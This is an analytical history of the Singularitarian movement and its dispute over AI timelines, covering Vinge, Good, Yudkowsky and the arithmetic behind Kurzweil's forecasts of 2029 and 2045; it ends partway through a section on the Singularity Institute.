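# The Singularitarian Movement and Its Dispute over Timelines

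## What "the singularity" meant and who the Singularitarians were

Singularitarians expect technology to create minds more intelligent than human ones, and they expect the world to change radically when it does. They call that point the singularity. From the mid-2000s, people who shared this expectation disagreed about whether anyone could predict when it would happen. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose books brought the idea to a wide public, gave specific years. Some activists and academics who took the same event seriously rejected those years or offered probabilities instead. The dispute was harder to follow because "the singularity" had several meanings by then, and some of them didn't refer to anything that could be dated.

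### From von Neumann to Vinge

Forecasts of runaway technology are older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

The word "singularity" came half a century later, almost in passing. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of a fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam paraphrased the conversation, and he gave no date or mechanism and did not mention thinking machines. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*,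 the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, printed the words as von Neumann's own and took them to mean that progress is exponential. Ulam mentioned only acceleration, which is a weaker claim, since many curves get steeper without being exponential.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But an explosion is not certain to follow, because each improvement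 might be harder to find than the one before, and the gains might shrink. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The paper also claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 (the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry has the text). Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, history will reach a point as impossible to see into as the middle of a black hole, and people will no longer understand the world. This worried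 Vinge partly as a novelist, because a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. Vinge later read Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and thought von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing", because Vinge's version requires the creation of something smarter than humans, not just fast progress.

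The fullest statement is Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "awake" and exceed human intelligence;
- large computer networks that do the same together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

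The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge concluded from this trend that the event would come within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge based his prediction of what happens next on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, which is slow, but humans can simulate them in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals, and it could build a still smarter successor in less time. Vinge doubted that governments could prevent this, because every advance in automation brings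 an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Fisher and Severini sort the paper's argument differently, into three mechanisms: constant acceleration, an intelligence explosion, and competition, which was new in 1993. They also present Vinge as arguing that the transformation is inevitable, though his text is a little more guarded. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and described a world in which it cannot. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the machines of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever wake up.

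### How the meaning drifted

In March 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was about to found the Singularity Institute, complained in a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that people had already lost track of what "singularity" meant. He reposted the letter in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a function goes to infinity. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where gravity becomes infinite and their models fail. Vinge borrowed the idea of models failing. Other people then looked for curves that go to infinity, which returned the word to its mathematical sense.

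Some of those curves had nothing to do with intelligence. World population fitted a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029, and people confused that date with Vinge's event. Another curve did concern intelligence. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and then AIs running on those computers take over. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though Yudkowsky called the speculation half-serious and physical limits would cut it short.

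Ordinary exponential growth has no mathematical singularity, because a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite at every date. Kurzweil conceded in 2005 that growth rates at the singularity will be finite, but so extreme that they appear to rupture history to unenhanced humans. The best-known version of the singularity therefore has no singular point on its curve, and Kurzweil has to choose how steep the curve must be to count as one.

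Two more definitions circulated among the Extropians, a group of technological optimists around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, defines the singularity as the time when progress is fastest, just before physical limits slow it down. People could confirm the date of such a singularity only by looking back. The FAQ then gives Vinge's version, a horizon past which nobody can say anything useful, and remarks that this horizon would move forward as time passes. A singularity in this sense has no date, because the horizon is always ahead.

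### Believers, then activists, then readers

The Extropian writer Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", according to the glossary *Lexicon of Terms*. Plus did little with the word. Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a movement, asked Plus for ownership of the word and received it, according to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The first step was a mailing list, which *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced for April of that year, with every subscription subject to approval.

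On 1 January 2000, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so thinking the event probable was no longer enough. Yudkowsky added two conditions. The singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology, which ruled out prophecy, and it had to be for everyone. Someone who worked toward a singularity hoping to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind was therefore not a Singularitarian. No condition concerned dates. Yudkowsky also argued that what people believe about the singularity should make little difference to what they do, so someone who expects only very fast economic growth should divide their efforts in much the same way as someone who expects a transformed planet.

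The movement was small, and its founder, Yudkowsky, was prominent. When someone on a mailing list suggested "Eliezerarians" as a better name, he replied "This is not a cult" and denied having authority over any other Singularitarian. The term "Singularitarian" spread slowly. More (2001) circulated a revised Extropian glossary that December and mentioned "singularitarian" among the obvious terms still to be added.

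Kurzweil's 2005 book brought the term "singularitarian" to a far larger public and loosened its meaning. Kurzweil defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life". This is less demanding than Yudkowsky's definition, because it doesn't require anyone to work toward a singularity. Later writers broadened the term again to include anyone who predicts a singularity, and Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps in jest, that those who kept the activist meaning call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

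These shifts explain why sources disagree about when the movement began. Fisher and Severini place its emergence in the 1980s and 1990s because they trace its ideas, which were in print from 1983. The Alignment Forum entry focuses on people who organised themselves to act, so it ties the early use of the word to the circle around the Singularity Institute, which dates from 2000. Both datings are reasonable for what they track, but neither marks a sharp beginning, since the word existed in 1991 and the mailing list in 1999.

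### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007), frustrated with the mixture of ideas he called "Singularity paste", separated it into three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect about as much change as they have lived through, but technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can say with fair precision when AI will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
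| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart can predict a superhuman one, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence, far above the human level, before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

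The second school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, which the Long Now Foundation describes as the region where light disappears from view. The third school's strong claim depends on a threshold that Good's argument lacked. Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average number triggered is *k*, one improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. This sum is ten when *k* is 0.9, so progress speeds up briefly and then stops, but it has no limit when *k* is above 1. Whether there is an explosion depends on whether the real value of *k* is above or below 1, which the argument does not settle.

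The three core claims are easy to hold together. If technology accelerates, tools that improve on human intelligence may come sooner than the past few decades suggest. Such tools would improve the intelligence that has produced all technology so far, which would speed up change again. And a world in which the smartest minds are no longer human is likely to be strange in a way that faster gadgets alone would not make it.

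The strong claims conflict with each other. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Futurists often use the name for the similar doubling in computing power per dollar. Doubling every two years from 2007 to 2099 gives 46 doublings, a factor of about 70 trillion. A forecaster who draws this curve usually also believes that AI will pass human intelligence before 2099.

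- From that point on, smarter minds than ours decide what to build. On the strong event-horizon claim nobody can say what they will do, so the part of the curve after it is worthless.
- Those minds also work at the speed of transistors, where engineers worked at the speed of neurons. On the strong explosion claim progress must then run faster than the old two-year doubling, so the curve is wrong, and wrong in a known direction.
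- That leaves the event horizon and the explosion, a conflict which the example does not cover. A rapid ascent to superintelligence is itself a prediction about the time after smarter-than-human minds. If that time is absolutely unpredictable, the ascent is too.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to forecasts that extend human-era trends past the arrival of superhuman AI. It doesn't rule out forecasting the arrival itself, which comes before the horizon and any explosion. Vinge could therefore hold the event-horizon view and still offer a range of years without contradiction. The 1993 paper draws on all three schools, taking its dates from the hardware trend, its view of what lies beyond from the "opaque wall", and the runaway from Good. The dispute over timelines therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as how reliable the trend is and whether computing power determines when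 AI arrives.

### What a timeline states

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, or superintelligence will arrive. The Extropian FAQ shows how such a forecast can come out as a year. It takes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, and gets 10¹⁷ bits per second for a brain. A personal computer of 1998 managed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. For the cost of hiring one engineer a company could buy about a hundred of them, which still left the computers short by a factor of 50,000. Sixteen doublings close a gap of that size, and at two years each they take 32 years, to 2030. (The most common guess, Hibbert and colleagues add, was 2035.)

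Each input is uncertain, which makes the date uncertain too. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by six to seven years. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of a brain, while others suspected the gap might be as large as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, closing those gaps takes about 20 or 66 years, which puts hardware parity in 2012 or 2058. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with false starts, and to come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

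These forecasts differ in how much uncertainty they report. Kurzweil's single date for the singularity, 2045, does not indicate how sure to be. Vinge gave more information by saying he would be "surprised" if it fell outside a range of years. However, he did not attach a probability to the range or show which years within it were more likely. Good gave one probability for one deadline, calling arrival "more probable than not" by the end of the twentieth century. His median, the year by which he thought arrival exactly as likely as not, was therefore somewhere before 2001.

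A full probability distribution gives the chance of arrival by each year, and it can show differences that a median hides. For example, two forecasters could both have a median of 2045. One gives a 10 percent chance by 2040 and 90 percent by 2050. The other gives 10 percent by 2030 and only 60 percent by 2100, with the rest spread over later centuries and "never". A newspaper could report that both predict 2045, but the first sees almost no reason to prepare for arrival by 2030, while the second sees a 10 percent chance of that and a 40 percent chance that nobody now working will live to see the arrival. A forecaster who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median.

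Probabilities express an uncertain opinion more honestly than a single year does, but they are also harder to prove wrong. One outcome rarely refutes a probability distribution unless its author gave that outcome almost no chance.

Critics describe the popular advocates of an early singularity as driven by hype, while the academic moderates, who take the idea seriously but reject confident dates, have a reputation for being scholarly. Both labels are claims about how people reached their forecasts, and they need checking against the arguments and the results. The timeline is also not the only source of division. The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing for *The Economist* in 2023, described the history after Vinge as a religious schism between those who hope for superhuman AI and those who fear it. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, he places Kurzweil and Yudkowsky on opposite sides for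 that reason, and dates hardly matter.

Individuals do not fit neatly on one side of this division either. Vinge was a university mathematician who gave specific years for the singularity. In March 2000, Yudkowsky mocked other people's projections of 2035 and 2040. Two months earlier, on the same day as the *Principles*, he had published *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). In it he proposed to reach the singularity through open-source AI and wrote that, given a prompt start, "the target date is 2010".

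## Ray Kurzweil's case for fixed dates

Kurzweil began forecasting technology because he had products to sell. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when they work. An inventor has to design for the components and prices of the year the product will go on sale, and Kurzweil compared this to a surfer catching a wave. He needed forecasts with dates, so he built models of how fast processors, memory and communications were improving.

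He also thinks that people who distrust long-range dates tend to make the mistake of extending the current pace of progress in a straight line, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. His favourite example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists doubted that anyone could sequence it in fifteen years, because a year's work had covered only one ten-thousandth of it. At a constant pace, the job would take 10,000 years. If output doubles every year, the yearly amounts, in ten-thousandths of the genome, are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their total passes 10,000 in the fourteenth year. The mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

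### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's name for the general pattern is the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, applies it to any process that builds on its own results, and the argument has four steps:

1. People use the products of one stage of technology to make the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers designed computers on computers.
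2. Improvements therefore multiply instead of adding up, so speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it. This raises the growth rate itself.
4. Any single method eventually runs out of room, and its progress follows an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. A new method takes over near the top, and its own S-curve continues the climb.

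The fourth step distinguishes Kurzweil's law from Moore's law. Kurzweil agreed that transistors could not shrink forever and expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But when he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 buys for 49 machines across the twentieth century, he found that the growth was much older than the microchip. It began with electromechanical calculators of the kind used in the 1890 US census and continued through relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law therefore described only the fifth technology in the series, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. Growth also accelerated, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

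A small mathematical model goes with the chart. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, so that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to spending times *V*. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*at*)*W*, and the solution is a double exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. (The formula printed in the essay is a slip: it simplifies to an exponent that grows with *t*², which is slower. The curve he fits to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.)

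The model's result depends heavily on the second assumption. If knowledge accumulated in proportion to the square root of computing power, for example because good ideas get harder to find, the first equation would give quadratic growth, with no constant doubling time. Kurzweil defends the assumption by pointing to the data. New methods had taken over four times in a century without breaking the curve, so sceptics who expect the next handover to fail have to explain why it should differ. He answers the standard comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food, by saying that technology draws on human ingenuity and its own earlier products. He expected it to stay clear of the physical limits of computation throughout this century.

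Kurzweil also claims more broadly that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. From this he derives "twenty thousand years of progress" for the twenty-first century, measured at the 2000 rate. He applies the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, whereas smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years. Neither number means much without a unit of progress. Kurzweil's dates depend on computing power because it has a unit.

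### How computing power leads to 2029

To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power in the same way as the Extropian FAQ, but the 2001 essay allows each connection 200 calculations per second where the FAQ allowed 1,000. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The fitted curve for $1,000 worth of computing is

log₁₀(calculations per second) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

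Setting the left side to 16.3, the logarithm of the brain estimate, gives a date late in 2023. The same formula gives the dates of his other milestones.

| What the money buys | Calculations per second | Year in the 2001 essay |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2059 |

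Kurzweil's estimates were slightly more favourable four years later. The questions and answers he published with *The Singularity Is Near* put the brain's requirement at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and $1,000 to buy it by 2020.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power could be far off. The best part of his case is his reply that, because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate causes only a small error in the date. If computing power doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, so an estimate that is a thousand times too low delays the hardware by only ten years. An error of a factor of 100, which was the gap between his figure and some lower estimates, shifts the date by between six and seven years.

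The 2029 forecast also leaves room for such errors. If $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2020, nine more doublings follow by 2029, so the forecast holds even if the brain needs 500 times more computing than he thought. A laboratory that can pay for a supercomputer has about another decade of margin. On Kurzweil's assumptions, a shortage of hardware is unlikely to prevent human-level AI in 2029.

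However, the same arithmetic cannot establish so precise a date. If the brain estimate could be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, the date could fall anywhere in a twenty-year window, and the calculation cannot pick out one year within it. It also assumes that the doubling continues on schedule. The calculation supports a claim about the first half of the century, but the choice of 2029 needs a separate justification.

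### From hardware to intelligence

Kurzweil calls fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and says that the organisation of the computation matters even more. His 2005 schedule therefore has a second track for software, in which researchers scan the brain, work out how its regions process information, and use those methods in machines.

He thought this track was exponential too. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling about every year, as were the databases of scans and models, and researchers were turning new data into working models quickly. By 2005 they had simulations of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons. IBM was building a simulation of about 10,000 neurons of the cortex. Kurzweil considered it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Allowing a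 few years to combine them with the speed and memory of computers, he expected human-level AI by the end of the decade. (In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* he puts the completed reverse engineering itself in 2029, which leaves no such allowance.)

Neuroscientists objected that the brain is far too complicated for this. Kurzweil answered that a model often gets simpler at a higher level. The physics of a single transistor is messy, but an engineer needs only a few formulas to describe a circuit of many transistors that multiplies two numbers. A brain region might likewise be easier to describe than one of its neurons, because much of the region's wiring starts out random and learning then organises it. He also pointed out that only a few hundred thousand bytes of genetic information separate humans from chimpanzees, so the design change behind human intelligence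 may be small.

These arguments make the task look finite, but they don't establish how long it will take. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, identifies this gap in its reconstruction of Kurzweil's argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain grows fast, but he never measures it in the same terms as the hardware or in years of work remaining. A scanner whose resolution doubles every year produces more data each year, but that doesn't show that understanding doubles too. The 2029 date requires that it roughly does.

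Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, puts more weight on a different route. It contrasts two ways of making software intelligent. One is to write down rules, as the makers of the 1970s medical program MYCIN did. But rules interact, and a set of *n* rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, which is 31 for five rules, 1,023 for ten, and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Even if very few combinations cause errors, each new rule eventually creates more problems than it fixes. The other way is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections adjust until the output is right. It finds the patterns in examples itself, so its builders can solve problems they don't understand.

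Limited hardware held back neural networks for decades. As a teenager in 1964, Kurzweil visited the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt, whose one-layer machine could read printed letters but failed when the font or size changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would fix this. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea, and networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than anyone could afford until the 2010s. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power a dollar could buy rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion.

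This argument is stronger than the one from brain scans because it connects hardware to software. If learning supplies the software and cheap computing makes learning possible, then the hardware trend is some evidence of when the software will arrive. The argument was not wholly new in 2024, since the 2001 essay had already listed trained neural networks as a route, predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the 2010s, and proposed having them read all of the world's literature. But at that time Kurzweil called copying the brain's design "the most compelling scenario", and he based his date of the end of the 2020s on the timetable for brain models. He has since shifted his reasoning for 2029 towards learning systems but kept the year.

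Kurzweil also cites a recent example to argue that experts are poor judges of this step. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest tasks for a machine, and estimated that it was at least twenty years away. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it. The example shows how an abrupt advance in machine learning can overturn an informed forecast, though one miss proves little about experts in general.

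### Why 2045

The date for human-level AI has a recognisable test attached. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The singularity has no such test, so he had to define it by a quantity. AI Impacts traces 2045 to a short calculation in the 2005 book:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
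- The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. (Kurzweil's range extends to 10²⁹.)
- All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, so the machines built in one year will equal the whole of humanity.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A year's new machines will then add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

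Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created each year to match all human intelligence by the early 2030s, but he considered this too small a change in human capability to count as the Singularity. He chose 2045 instead, writing that the intelligence created that year will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". AI Impacts asks why a billion should be the threshold. Something drastic might have to happen by the time machines reach that level, but this doesn't explain why adding the equivalent of all human intelligence every year wouldn't transform the world a decade earlier, so 2045 looks late if Kurzweil is right about the hardware and software.

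Another weakness of the calculation is that it requires computing power to double much more often than the familiar once a year. Going from 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s takes 30 doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. Starting from the top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s would still take 20 doublings, or one every eight months. At one doubling a year, even that higher starting point would not lead to 10²⁶ until the early 2050s. The 2045 date therefore depends on double exponential growth, in which growth keeps getting faster, but the 2029 date does not.

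### A law for the whole universe

Kurzweil applies the law to more than computers. He sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and evolution as a process that has created patterns of increasing order since the Big Bang. *The Singularity Is Near* divides this history into six epochs, each using the information-processing methods of the one before.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
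|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neural activity |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

Kurzweil's evidence is a chart on which the gap between one major event and the next shrinks steadily, from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The events form a fairly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Someone choosing the events could produce such a line without meaning to, so Kurzweil repeated the exercise with fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same slope. This answers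 the charge that he picked the events himself, but all fifteen lists might still share a bias, since people everywhere remember more of the recent past.

Kurzweil calculates the dates 2029 and 2045 using only the price of computing and the estimate for the brain. The longer history adds confidence in them. If the acceleration has lasted for billions of years, through extinctions and ice ages, it seems unlikely to stop in the next few decades. Fisher and Severini note that Kurzweil can go further than writers who call the singularity merely probable, because on his account it is built into the direction of the universe. He calls it a "destiny", a word that has led some critics to treat the theory as religious.

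Kurzweil also considers the outcome close to inevitable because he thinks technological progress, like a gas, is easier to predict as a whole than in its parts. Physicists can't predict the path of one molecule, but they can predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very reliably. Similarly, he argues, nobody can say which company or chip design will succeed, but the combined result of thousands of competing projects follows a smooth curve. This explains how a forecaster who is often wrong about products could be right about trends. The comparison is weaker if the projects depend on each other. The motions of gas molecules average out because they are largely independent, but chip companies share suppliers, customers and the same laws of physics, so a single obstacle could slow all of them at once.

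Kurzweil considers the technology inevitable, but he does not think a good outcome is guaranteed. He thinks that a ban on dangerous research would only drive it underground, away from the responsible scientists who could build defences. He accepts that biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI could cause a catastrophe, and in the 2024 introduction he warns that if people fail to meet the challenges, "our very survival is in question".

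### Bestsellers, talks and a university

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was a bestseller and contained his first forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. A magazine profile, *Kurzweil’s law* (2001), credited the book with reviving the debate about machine intelligence and described Kurzweil as telling the world about each new thing "through a megaphone". He later recalled that Stanford University held a conference about the forecast in 2000. By his account in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of updates on his work, about 80 percent of the several hundred AI experts there agreed that human-level AI would come but disagreed with him about the date, expecting it to take a hundred years.

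Kurzweil's 2005 book extended the argument with more than forty graphs of exponential trends, and a documentary about his life followed in 2011. He also spoke at TED and at expensive conferences. *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a 2010 article in IEEE Spectrum, reported that he commanded "very impressive speaker fees" for these talks. Its main complaint was that many of his shorter-range predictions were too loosely worded to be proved wrong.

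Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE technology competitions, writes in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* that he and Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008. Based in California, it taught people to understand and use exponentially advancing technologies. In 2010 it charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and $25,000 for a ten-week graduate programme.

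The courses extended Kurzweil's old problem as an inventor to every manager, who now had to prepare for what technology would be able to do by the time a plan was complete. Diamandis still makes this appeal. When he announced a May 2026 event with Kurzweil, he asked readers whether they were building companies that use superintelligence, and what it would mean for their investments and their children. Such advice needs a date, because an executive can do little with the news that machines will surpass people at some unknown time. An organisation that sells the advice therefore has a commercial interest in dates, though this is not evidence that the dates are wrong.

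### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil has not changed either date. In a 2026 interview with Diamandis, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said, "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.) The entrepreneur Elon Musk had predicted 2026, but Kurzweil thought that people would not be convinced that early, and perhaps not in 2027 or 2028 either. He had told Science Friday in 2024 that AGI would probably arrive before 2029, though he saw no reason to change his forecast. In June 2026, the notice for another interview, Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil Predicts AI Will Change Humanity Completely by 2030* (2026), described the date as "increasingly conservative". Most AI experts once considered Kurzweil wildly optimistic, but he joked in the 2024 book that he was now in the "slow-timelines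 camp".

Kurzweil has made his test for 2029 harder, which counts in his favour. In 1999 it was the Turing test. In the 2026 interview, as summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he defined human-level AI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine their insights, arguing that the Turing test only requires a machine to match an ordinary person. The change is smaller than it looks, because he had already argued that a machine able to pass the Turing test would have to hide how much better than people it was at most things.

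The gains Kurzweil predicts for 2045, by contrast, have shrunk. In 2005 he predicted that machines in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* he said people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. At an MIT talk in October 2025, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), the gain was a millionfold, and Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the 2026 interview gives a factor of 1,000. Some of these figures compare different things, and the last is second-hand. Still, at one doubling a year, a thousandfold gain comes twenty years before a billionfold one, so a date derived from the larger figure should move earlier when the figure shrinks.

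Hardware has also improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and concluded that "we have kept on schedule". That is between 13 and 14 doublings in roughly eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is the rate he now gives. The yearly doubling he described in 2005 would have produced a factor of about 260,000. The 2029 forecast has enough slack to absorb the resulting delay of some four to six years, but the calculation behind 2045 does not. Even in the most favourable case, it needs 20 doublings from the early 2030s, which at sixteen months each would take almost 27 years, until around the end of the 2050s.

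Kurzweil can reply that hardware is only part of the gain. In the recollections in *Ray Kurzweil*, he multiplies the improvement in chips by the improvement in software, and better algorithms could make up for the missing doublings in hardware. He could also drop the billionfold threshold, the weakest part of the derivation. Either change would give him a new argument for 2045, because the published one depends on computing power per dollar doubling faster than it has.

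## The Singularity Institute and its separation from Kurzweil

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for the website Bloggingheads.tv. In a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan recalls that the conversation went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake was easy to make, since the two men had helped start the same annual conference and the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, listed Kurzweil among its directors. Yudkowsky says in the later interview that Moore's law can't predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. The only threshold he cares about is when AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He says nobody has a graph of progress toward that threshold, so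 nobody can know whether it is near or far.

### A threshold without a curve

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, worked this position out as an argument. Luke Muehlhauser was then the institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon was a researcher there. They do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that hardware sets the pace for software, or that technology grows exponentially and not along an S-curve. Kurzweil's dates would suffer if any of these assumptions failed. Muehlhauser and Salamon defend three claims that do not need them:

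1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow and produce vastly superhuman AI.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

For the first claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon list factors that could change the pace of AI research. It might slow down if Moore's law ends, the easy discoveries run out, or a catastrophe sets science back. It might speed up with cheaper hardware, better algorithms, larger collections of data, progress in neuroscience, and the money that a successful developer could make. Nobody can combine these factors to predict a year. AI forecasters also have a poor record, so Muehlhauser and Salamon think it equally misguided to be 90 percent confident that AI will arrive within the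 century or that it won't. That leaves a probability between 10 and 90 percent for the whole century, which is enough to justify preparing but far too vague to give a date.

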